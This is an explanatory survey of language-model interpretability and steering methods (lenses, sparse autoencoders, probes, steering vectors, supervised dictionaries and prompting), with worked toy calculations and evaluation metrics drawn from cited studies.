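# Interpretability and control in language models: how lenses, sparse autoencoders, probes, steering vectors, supervised dictionaries and prompts compare

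## What it means to read a language model and to steer it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Steering is the attempt to change what it writes without retraining it. The two have developed together because both largely work on the long vectors of numbers that a model computes between input and output, and because researchers have often justified interpretability by the promise of steering.

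Suppose someone wants a model to bring coffee into whatever it writes, including its continuation of "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used both this topic and these opening words in its tests. The obvious way is to ask for coffee in the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example prompt that starts with an instruction to always work the concept of baseball into responses, followed by the real request, such as one for a poem. The same wording could be used with coffee. The other way leaves the prompt unchanged. While the model is computing, a program adds a vector that represents coffee to the model's numbers at one layer, and the computation then continues.

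A prompt that gets a model to write about coffee shows that the model can follow the instruction, which is expected if its developers trained it to follow instructions. It doesn't show where or in what form the network represents coffee. Editing the model's activations with a vector labelled "coffee" is less reliable but more informative. If the text then mentions coffee, the vector has some causal effect, at that layer, on whether the model writes about coffee. If the text mentions beans instead, the label is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" seemed to represent "beans" and "coffee beans" more than coffee, and increased mentions of coffee only some of the time.

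Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering through a feature as a causal experiment, and would take success as confirmation of the feature's label. However, a successful edit may have found only one of several structures that carry a concept. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, and point out that other structures in the same model may also carry the concept of refusal. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector or the layer may be wrong, or the push may have been too weak.

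### From text to activations and back

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "photoperiodism" may become several tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and its layers then change that vector one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. All activations in a given model have the same number of entries, from several hundred in a small model to many thousands in a large one.

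Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which a layer does not replace an activation but adds to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, which leaves out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the activation. Attn, the attention part of the layer, brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output. The activation at any layer is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added.

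Edits are practical because each layer adds its output to a running sum. A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it, and every later layer computes from the altered total. Attention also carries the edit's effects to later tokens, but not to earlier ones, because models of this kind compute each activation only from its own token and those before it. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are identical in both, so no method could tell the two meanings apart at that point, and the difference can only appear on later tokens.

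*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a model's final activation is used to produce text. The unembedding matrix, at the end of the network, maps this activation to one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, from which a program draws the next token. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The matrix has one column per token, and the score for "coffee" is the dot product of the activation with the "coffee" column, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A word like "coffee" therefore has a direction at the last layer by design. Researchers have had to find out by experiment whether it also has one in the middle of the network, and whether concepts that are not single words have directions at all.

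### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of its appeal to a 2013 discovery about the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model. In those vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so about the same step leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs.

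Suppose an activation has only two dimensions, x = (3, 1), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, represents coffee. The projection of x onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which measures how strongly coffee is present in x. Steering with a strength of 5 adds 5v = (3, 4) to x, giving a new activation of (6, 5). Its projection onto v is 7.6, an increase equal to the steering strength.

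The 2.6 is harder to interpret than to calculate. Warmth comes in degrees, but a text does not contain more or less of the Golden Gate Bridge in the same sense. For entities and for properties without degrees, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reading the projection as strength of representation, which is roughly how much evidence the input gives for the thing, or how salient the input makes it, for predicting the next token.

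The word "linear" also covers more than one claim. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three: that a simple classifier can read the concept off an activation, that adding a direction changes the output, and that an activation is a sum of such directions. One can be true without the others, and most of the disagreement over reading and steering is about how often the first two are true together. Lee and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Park and colleagues that connects these two. Under a suitable choice of inner product (the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number), the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it share one description. If this held throughout a network, a method that reads well would almost automatically steer well. But the proof covers only the last layer, immediately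 before the unembedding matrix, and researchers mostly read and steer in earlier layers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for both tasks, directions that detect a concept well but steer towards it badly.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week and the months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a single example is enough to confirm it. Whether researchers find a direction also depends heavily on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a study that trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model of the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell white pieces from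 black ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of the seven layers, which showed that the activations did encode the information linearly.

Models appear to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. This idea is called superposition, and Barez and colleagues are careful to call it a hypothesis. If it is right, the directions for these concepts can't all be at exact right angles, only nearly so, and a push along one is also a slight push along others. If the dot product of the directions for coffee and tea is 0.1, then adding 5 units of coffee also adds half a unit of tea. Superposition would also explain why single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, so often respond to several unrelated things, and why researchers look for directions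 instead.

### Six methods

Most of the work on reading and steering uses one of six tools. A lens converts a middle-layer activation into scores over vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, while the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues presented in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), first applies a correction learned for that layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained without labels to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of thousands. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction added to activations while the model generates text. It is commonly computed as a difference in means, the average activation on examples with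 the concept minus the average on examples without it. A supervised dictionary is a set of directions, one for each concept named in advance, learned from labelled examples. Prompting puts the request into words, without directly reading or changing activations.

### Encode, edit, decode

These tools are awkward to compare because their results come in different forms: a ranking of tokens, a handful of numbered features, a yes or no. Bhalla and colleagues brought most of them under a single scheme. An encoder f turns an activation x into a list z of readable items. Someone edits the list, which becomes z′. A decoder g then turns the edited list back into an activation x′, and the model carries on from there:

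z = f(x), z′ = Edit(z), x′ = g(z′)

The encoder is usually a matrix multiplication followed by a simple function, z = σ(x·D). Each column of D corresponds to one readable item, and σ often leaves its input unchanged. In the coffee example, the experimenter raises the entry for coffee in z, and g computes an activation to match the new z.

| Method | Items in the list z | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
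| Logit lens | Vocabulary tokens | Unembedding matrix | Added later: an approximate inverse of that matrix |
| Tuned lens | Vocabulary tokens | Learned map, then unembedding matrix | Added later: an approximate inverse of the two together |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features in need of labels | Learned | Learned together with the encoder |
| Linear probe | One concept | Learned weights | Added later: add the weights to x |
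| Steering vector | One concept | None needed; a dot product with the vector can serve | Add the vector to x |
| Supervised dictionary | Named concepts | Dot product with each direction | Add the chosen direction to x |
| Prompt | None | None | None |

Among lenses, probes and SAEs, only the SAE has an explicit way to turn the items it reads out back into activations, because it is trained to encode activations and then reconstruct them. Bhalla and colleagues had to supply decoders for the others. A steering vector is designed to edit activations, and any use for reading them is secondary. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, the directions of a supervised dictionary are used for both reading and steering. Taking a direction's dot product with an activation gives a detection score, and adding the direction to the activation changes the output. Prompts fall outside this scheme. They can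 serve as a baseline for control, but they provide no account of the activations that anyone could check.

The edit also differs between methods. For lenses and SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen entry to α times the largest entry in z, so any α above 1 makes coffee the largest entry, whatever the prompt. For probes and steering vectors, they computed x′ = x + αv. α is the steering strength in both formulas, but a value of 2 means something different in each. They had to tune α for every method and model, and sometimes for every topic.

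Decoding can do damage even without an edit, because g(f(x)) rarely equals x exactly, and whatever is lost is missing from the rest of the computation. Bhalla and colleagues report the size of this loss relative to the activation, ||g(f(x)) − x|| / ||x||, where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid the problem for SAEs by computing the difference x − g(f(x)) before the edit. They then fix the chosen feature at a set value (called clamping), decode, and add the difference back, so the activation moves only along that feature's direction.

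One drawback of judging explanations by intervention is that a method's score depends on its decoder as much as on its encoder. A lens might read a layer quite accurately and still score badly because the approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix is crude. The same goes for a probe, whose weights were only meant to classify. To some extent, Bhalla and colleagues were testing the decoders they had added. But without intervention we would have to accept untested labels, and the coffee feature that turned out to be about beans is a fair argument against that.

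### Four axes and a proposed order

Someone who has to choose a method will care about four things.

Explanation fidelity is how closely a feature's label matches the effect of changing that feature on the model's output. A feature labelled "coffee" has high fidelity if changing it makes the model write about coffee, and lower fidelity if it makes the model write about beans.

Feature flexibility is how freely a user can choose which concepts a method covers. A lens is limited to the model's vocabulary, which has an entry for "coffee" but none for a disposition such as truthfulness. An SAE covers the features its training happened to find, which can be quite abstract but may not include the one a user wants. Probes, steering vectors and supervised dictionaries can cover any concept that has labelled examples, and a prompt can cover any concept its writer can describe.

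Methods also differ in how much data and computing they need. The logit lens needs no training, while an SAE needs a great deal, and then labels for thousands of features.

The last axis is steering performance, which is how well the method brings the concept into the output while keeping the text useful.

Bhalla and colleagues proposed an order along these lines. Lenses give the most faithful explanations because each of their features is a token, so nobody has to guess its label, but their fixed vocabulary makes them poor at control for most real purposes. Steering vectors and prompts are more promising for control but explain little. These two ends of the order look more settled than the middle. In the revised version of February 2025, Bhalla and colleagues put supervised dictionaries there. In the first version, of November 2024, they had put SAEs there, remarking that SAEs balance the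 two kinds of method but also suffer from the problems of both.

The original evidence for it was fairly narrow: ten topics, each a word or short phrase like "coffee", "chess" or "New York", tested in three models, the largest of which was Llama2-7b, from 2023. Bhalla and colleagues chose such topics partly because a program can check for them and partly because the lenses' vocabulary was sure to contain them. That is reasonable for what they call an upper bound, a test of how well the methods do in the easiest setting, but it means the lenses were never tested on a concept outside their vocabulary.

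Even if the order holds more widely, its cause is unclear. The parts of an activation that reveal a concept may not be the parts that later layers act on. The order could equally result from training, since probes were trained to classify and lenses to predict, and neither was trained to steer. The tests may also contribute, because their results depend heavily on the choice of topics and on decoders that the testers built themselves. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires care about what each measure counts.

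### What the measures count

Detection needs no edit, since a method only gives each passage of text a score for coffee. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random passage with coffee scores higher than a random passage without it. Suppose two passages with coffee score 0.9 and 0.4, and two passages without it score 0.6 and 0.1. The coffee passage scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Wu and colleagues made the task harder by including passages that use a related word in a different sense, which a detector that relies on the word alone would wrongly flag.

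AUROC does not depend on how rare a concept is. If 10 of 1,000 passages mention coffee, a detector that flags all 10 and 5 per cent of the rest raises about 50 false alarms, so most of the passages it flags do not mention coffee. Wu and colleagues therefore also report F1 scores on a set in which about 1 per cent of passages contain the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged passages that contain the concept, and recall, the share of passages with the concept that are flagged. Neither AUROC nor F1 takes the model's output into account. A high score is evidence that the activation contains information about coffee, but later layers may never use that information, as Barez and colleagues stress in the case of probes.

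Bhalla and colleagues measure explanation fidelity by the intervention success rate, which is the share of edited outputs in which the concept appears. They had the models generate 30 tokens and checked whether the word or phrase was there. The check takes little compute and requires no subjective judgment, but it is crude. If the concept is "coffee", it counts thirty repetitions of the word as a success but misses a paragraph about espresso that never uses it. They also record a finer measure, the probability that the model assigns to tokens related to the topic, which can rise even when none of those tokens appears in the text.

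Coherence ratings are meant to detect failures such as a response that repeats "coffee" thirty times. Bhalla and colleagues used another model, Llama3.1-8b, to rate each response from 1 to 10 for grammar and comprehension, ignoring unfinished sentences. They accepted ratings within one point of the average for unedited text. Their request didn't ask Llama to judge whether the response suited the prompt, so fluent prose on the wrong subject can score well.

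Steering strength α has no common unit across methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compare methods by the normalised edit distance, ||x′ − x|| / ||x||, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. In the two-dimensional example, the change (3, 4) has length 5 and the original (3, 1) has length √10, about 3.16, so the distance is about 1.58. The distance does not depend on the direction of the change, so edits of the same relative size can have very different effects. It also doesn't apply to prompting, which makes no edit to an activation, so Bhalla and colleagues compare prompting with the other methods by plotting coherence against success.

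The overall steering score of Wu and colleagues tries to capture usefulness in one number. The model receives an ordinary instruction while a method steers it towards the concept, and a second language model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. For ratings a, b and c the score is their harmonic mean:

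score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any one rating is 0, the harmonic mean is 0. For example, if a user asks for a packing list and gets a well-written essay on coffee, the ratings might be 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean would then be 0, while the ordinary average would be 1.33.

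Because strength matters so much, Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths for each concept on ten instructions, pick the best strength on five of them, and report the score on the other five. This way, no method is scored on the instructions used to choose its strength. The scale is coarse. Each response gets three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, which can only combine to a score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and any other value comes from averaging across responses. A mean of 0.9 could come from a method that scores 2 on 45% of responses and 0 on the rest, or from one that scores 1 on 90% and 0 on the rest.

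## Reading and editing a model through its vocabulary: logit lens and tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on OpenAI's GPT-2. Take the activation of one token after layer 12 of a 48-layer model. Apply the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W, and sort the scores:

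z = norm(h_ℓ)·W

The resulting list shows what the model would predict if the last 36 layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After the fragment "an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it showed "million" and then settled on a comma, where the abstract had "billion". Early layers usually gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and a fairly good guess appeared by about the middle. There were exceptions. When a sentence called for a repeat of the word "plasma", the word reached the top of the list only in the very last layers. The model must have kept it somewhere in its activations until then, which fits nostalgebraist's own caveat that the lens shows only part of what they contain.

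The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, but the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Its layers add to a running sum, so they keep the same coordinates by default, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

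### Why early layers need a correction

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in the openly available models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the last token the model had read, in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also systematically biased towards some tokens. Its probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the KL divergence between the outputs of a small and a much larger Pythia model is 0.0068 bits.

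They give two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves this out. The coordinates also drift, so that the same direction can mean different things at layers far apart. The tuned lens has a correction for each problem, a constant vector b_ℓ and a matrix A_ℓ, learned separately for every layer:

z = norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)·W

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three tokens, whose columns in the unembedding matrix are (0, 1) for coffee, (1, 0) for tea and (−1, 0) for dog. Its later layers turn every activation a quarter turn anticlockwise. This example ignores the rescaling. An early activation of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the model outputs "coffee". The logit lens applied to (1, 0) gives "tea", but the tuned lens gives "coffee" if A_ℓ makes the same quarter turn. Early layers need more correction than late ones because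 their activations pass through more layers, and so drift more, before the output.

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens by freezing the model and adjusting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all, and used no human labels. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in every model they tried, with much less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the lens, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately, so the lens was relying on information that the model uses.

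A tuned lens can improve predictions without revealing more about the activation being read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined a tuned lens on the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, A_ℓ had hardly any effect, and the lens's whole advantage came from b_ℓ. This constant can improve predictions by favouring common words, but it carries no information about a particular activation because it is the same for every input. A tuned lens may also make answers readable only slightly earlier than the logit lens does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to forecast whether a steering vector will work. On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to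 15, and a tuned lens made answers appear only two to five layers sooner.

### From reading to editing

Bhalla and colleagues use the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix to convert edited scores back into an activation. This gives the activation whose scores have the smallest total squared error relative to the edited scores.

In the toy model, the activation (1, 0) has scores of 0 for coffee, 1 for tea and −1 for dog. With α = 2, the edit sets coffee to twice the largest score, so the requested scores are (2, 1, −1). The pseudoinverse gives the activation (1, 2), which has exactly these scores. The change, (0, 2), has length 2 and the original activation has length 1, so the normalised edit distance is 2.

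This edit changes only coffee's score because coffee's column is at right angles to the other two. Suppose the edit raises tea to 2 instead. The requested scores are then (0, 2, −1), but no activation can produce them because tea and dog point in opposite directions. The pseudoinverse gives the closest activation, (1.5, 0), with scores of (0, 1.5, −1.5). Tea falls short of its target, and dog's score changes even though it was meant to stay at −1. A real model has far more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so edits usually involve such compromises.

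A little algebra shows what sort of edit this is. If decoding without an edit returns the original activation, then

x′ = x + (α·max(z) − z_i)·p_i

where z_i is the current score of the chosen token and p_i is that token's row in the pseudoinverse. For coffee, p_i is (0, 1) and the bracket is 2, which gives the change (0, 2) again. A lens edit is therefore a steering vector in disguise. It adds a fixed direction for each token, with a strength that depends on the current scores.

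How much decoding loses without an edit depends heavily on the model. Bhalla and colleagues report these losses, relative to the activation's length:

| Lens | Llama2-7b | GPT2-small | Gemma2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.00005 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Tuned lens | 0.005 | 0.32 | not measured |

A pseudoinverse loses nothing if the token columns span the whole activation space, as expected with so many tokens. The larger errors may come from another step, such as the rescaling. The text the models wrote from these reconstructed activations was generally about as coherent as usual, so the errors did less harm than their size suggests.

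Even the smallest lens edits that Bhalla and colleagues tried made the text noticeably worse, and the useful range looks narrow. With a logit-lens edit of distance 0.6, Gemma2-2b wrote a few passable sentences about daydreaming in a coffee shop, which the judging model rated 6 out of 10. In another example, at 0.7, it repeatedly listed coffee shops and was rated 2. Llama2-7b, edited through the tuned lens, wrote a decent haiku about coffee at 0.4 but repeated the word "coffee" many times at 0.5. These are single examples from different prompts, so the exact figures mean little.

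Bhalla and colleagues also repeated the test at every layer of GPT2-small for the topics beauty, coffee and dogs, with α fixed. Edits through either lens succeeded far more often in late layers than in early ones, as the drift in coordinates would suggest. But a fixed α does not produce an equally large edit at each layer. When they raised α a great deal, the success rate came close to 100 per cent at every layer, so early edits can also get the word into the text if they are strong enough.

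### What a vocabulary leaves out

Each feature of a lens is a single token, so Bhalla and colleagues could not run their French-language test on the lenses. A vocabulary may well contain the word "French", but raising its score can get the model to mention French rather than write in it. For abstract concepts, someone has to choose a list of related words by hand, and the result depends on how well the list captures the concept.

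A lens also favours the next word over what the text has been about so far. The unembedding matrix is trained only to turn the last activation at each token into scores for the next token, and the tuned lens learns to match those scores. If a text has been about coffee for six sentences and the next word is "and", the activation may well represent coffee, which the model will use again shortly, but a lens that predicts well will rank "and" first. The same bias may explain why strong lens edits so often end in repetition, since they push for "coffee" as the next word at every token.

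### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed a lens in 2026 to get around this bias. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in a final-layer activation changes when one makes a tiny change to each number in an earlier one. They compute it for the effect of one token's activation on the final activations of that token and all later ones, then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

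J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

z = norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)·W

The top tokens are the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write now or later, across many contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to search for hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, describes the logit lens as the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The three lenses therefore differ only in one matrix per layer and, for the tuned lens, a constant.

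At predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, the tuned lens was the best of the three at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The order changed when Gurnee and colleagues looked for intermediate steps that a model has to work out but never writes down. On one prompt, Sonnet had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. Over six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens found the most intermediate steps in every set and the tuned lens found the fewest overall. On two sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens found almost none.

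The Jacobian lens was also better for editing. It has a direction for each token, and Gurnee and colleagues can swap an activation's components along two of these directions while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In the toy model, with the token columns as the directions, swapping coffee and tea turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so coffee gains what tea loses. On a prompt about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often. Barez and colleagues conclude that these two older lenses are of little use for intervention. That seems slightly too strong, since Bhalla and colleagues did produce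 passable text about coffee with them.

For lenses, this is good evidence that much of the gap between reading and steering comes from what a method learns to match. It calls for caution, though, because Gurnee and colleagues were testing their own invention on their own company's models, and they hoped it would find hidden intermediate steps. Their distinction between causal and correlational lenses is also less sharp than it sounds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian to the best linear readout of an activation, and describes how real activations depart from the idealised case in which the two agree. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which comes from outside Anthropic, offers some support. It reports tests on open models in which the lens was better than other linear methods at finding directions with lasting effects on the output.

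The new lens also has limits. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they revert to showing the next token. Success also depends heavily on the subject. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers failed in all 48. The lens also doesn't solve the problem with French. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

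### Longer words and phrases

The Jacobian lens still works one token at a time, so the concept of blackmail shows up as the fragments "black" and "ext". *U-Space* (2026) uses the same averaging to study a model's uncertainty, but it also builds its directions from individual anchor tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For one, which they call the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before the word. They averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and adjusted for how activations normally vary. The resulting lens can handle "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Exchanging Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but exchanging only the first tokens of their names did not. Words of up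 to four tokens worked about as well as single-token words. The method needs a few hundred runs of the model per word and a vocabulary fixed in advance, and it has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer. It is also close to a difference in means, with the passages written for each word serving as labelled examples, so it covers more words than an ordinary lens but takes more work to build.

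The oracle lens describes activations with short phrases instead of a fixed vocabulary. One fine-tuned model proposes the phrases, another turns them into directions, and training rewards phrases whose directions together reconstruct the activation. On a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. On average, the phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in activations, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions. The method requires training two extra models.

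## Finding features without labels: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and unlike an ordinary lens, it isn't limited to the model's vocabulary. But the labels on its features are guesses.

### Training

In an SAE, the list z of feature values is much longer than the activation x, and nearly all its entries are zero. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen, the encoder and decoder are:

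z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Training sets the two matrices and the two constant vectors. Row i of W_dec is a direction d_i in activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. SAEs tested for steering commonly have between 16,000 and 131,000 features.

The function σ keeps the list sparse and has several versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ_i and sets any value below it to zero. Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

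The training loss has a term for reconstruction and usually a penalty for using too many features:

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ·S(z)

For JumpReLU, S(z) is the number of nonzero features. For ReLU, it is usually the sum of their values. Top-k needs no penalty because k fixes how many features can be active. A larger λ gives a sparser list and a worse reconstruction.

For example, an SAE might have three features with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1), and an encoder that uses the same three vectors, with the constants set to zero. For the activation x = (3, 4.5), the dot products are 5.4, 3 and −4.5. If every threshold is 4, JumpReLU keeps only the first feature, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.09. With λ = 0.1 and one active feature, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

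This loss trains an SAE to reconstruct activations using few active features. Researchers hope these features will correspond to concepts, but the loss has no term for what a feature means or for what the model writes.

### From numbers to labels

An SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so another language model usually labels them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B. They showed it 40 examples from across each feature's range of activity and asked for a short explanation. They then gave it the explanation with 100 new texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and asked it which were which. The detection score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5. For SAEs with about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored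 below 0.62.

A good detection score means that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not necessarily what happens when someone changes the feature. The encoder's weights determine when the feature is active, while the decoder's direction d_i determines what an edit adds to the activation. Paulo and Belrose started each decoder as a copy of its encoder, but the two can diverge during training. Automatic labelling is based on the encoder's side and steering uses the decoder's, so steering with a feature labelled "coffee" could make a model write about something else.

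Heap and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores on such metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and computes with. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on randomised models for comparison.

Labels can also be too shallow. Many studies take their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations for the Gemma Scope features. Wu and colleagues used these labels, most of them written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and found that they often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why SAEs scored poorly in their benchmark.

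### Clamping and adding

Once someone has chosen feature i, there are two common ways to steer with it. One is clamping, which Jørgensen and Hansen use, carrying over the reconstruction error e:

e = x − x̂(z)

z′ = z, with entry i set to α

x′ = x̂(z′) + e

They do this at every token. All the other features have the same values in z and z′, so their contributions cancel, and the whole procedure reduces to

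x′ = x + (α − z_i)·d_i

In the example, clamping the first feature to 10 gives a decoded activation of (6, 8). Adding the error term e = (−0.24, 0.18) gives x′ = (5.76, 8.18). Adding 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 units of (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation (3, 4.5) gives the same x′. For a given α, the edit depends only on d_i and the feature's current value.

The other way is to add the direction without looking at the current value:

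x′ = x + α·m_i·d_i

Here m_i is typically the largest value the feature has reached on some set of texts, which puts α on a comparable scale for different features. This edit is an ordinary steering vector taken from an SAE, and it uses the encoder only to find m_i.

The difference matters most when a feature is already active. Clamping sets it to α everywhere, which weakens it wherever it was above α, whereas adding always pushes by the same amount. When Wu and colleagues tried both on Gemma 2 models, clamping had an average overall steering score of 0.088 out of 2, compared with 0.165 for adding, though the gap was much smaller on the 9B model than on the 2B one. A variant that could only raise a feature scored 0.090, so weakening active features was not the main problem. Jørgensen and Hansen later got far better scores with clamping, which suggests that the choice of feature and label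 matters more than the formula.

### Missing and unstable features

The reconstruction loss favours common topics. A feature for a rare topic seldom helps to rebuild an activation, so training may never produce one. Even when it does, the feature may not cover the same inputs that a user would group together. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that a larger SAE can split one feature of a smaller SAE into several more specific ones. A general feature can also have gaps. If an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", the general feature may not activate on "lion".

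Paulo and Belrose tested whether the features are at least the same each time. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the random numbers from which training started. They then matched the features of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1.)

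SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features, while those trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their 131,000. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. When nine were trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The lack of overlap is more worrying because some of the unshared features were perfectly clear, although features that appeared in more SAEs tended to have better detection scores. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer, often non-English words.

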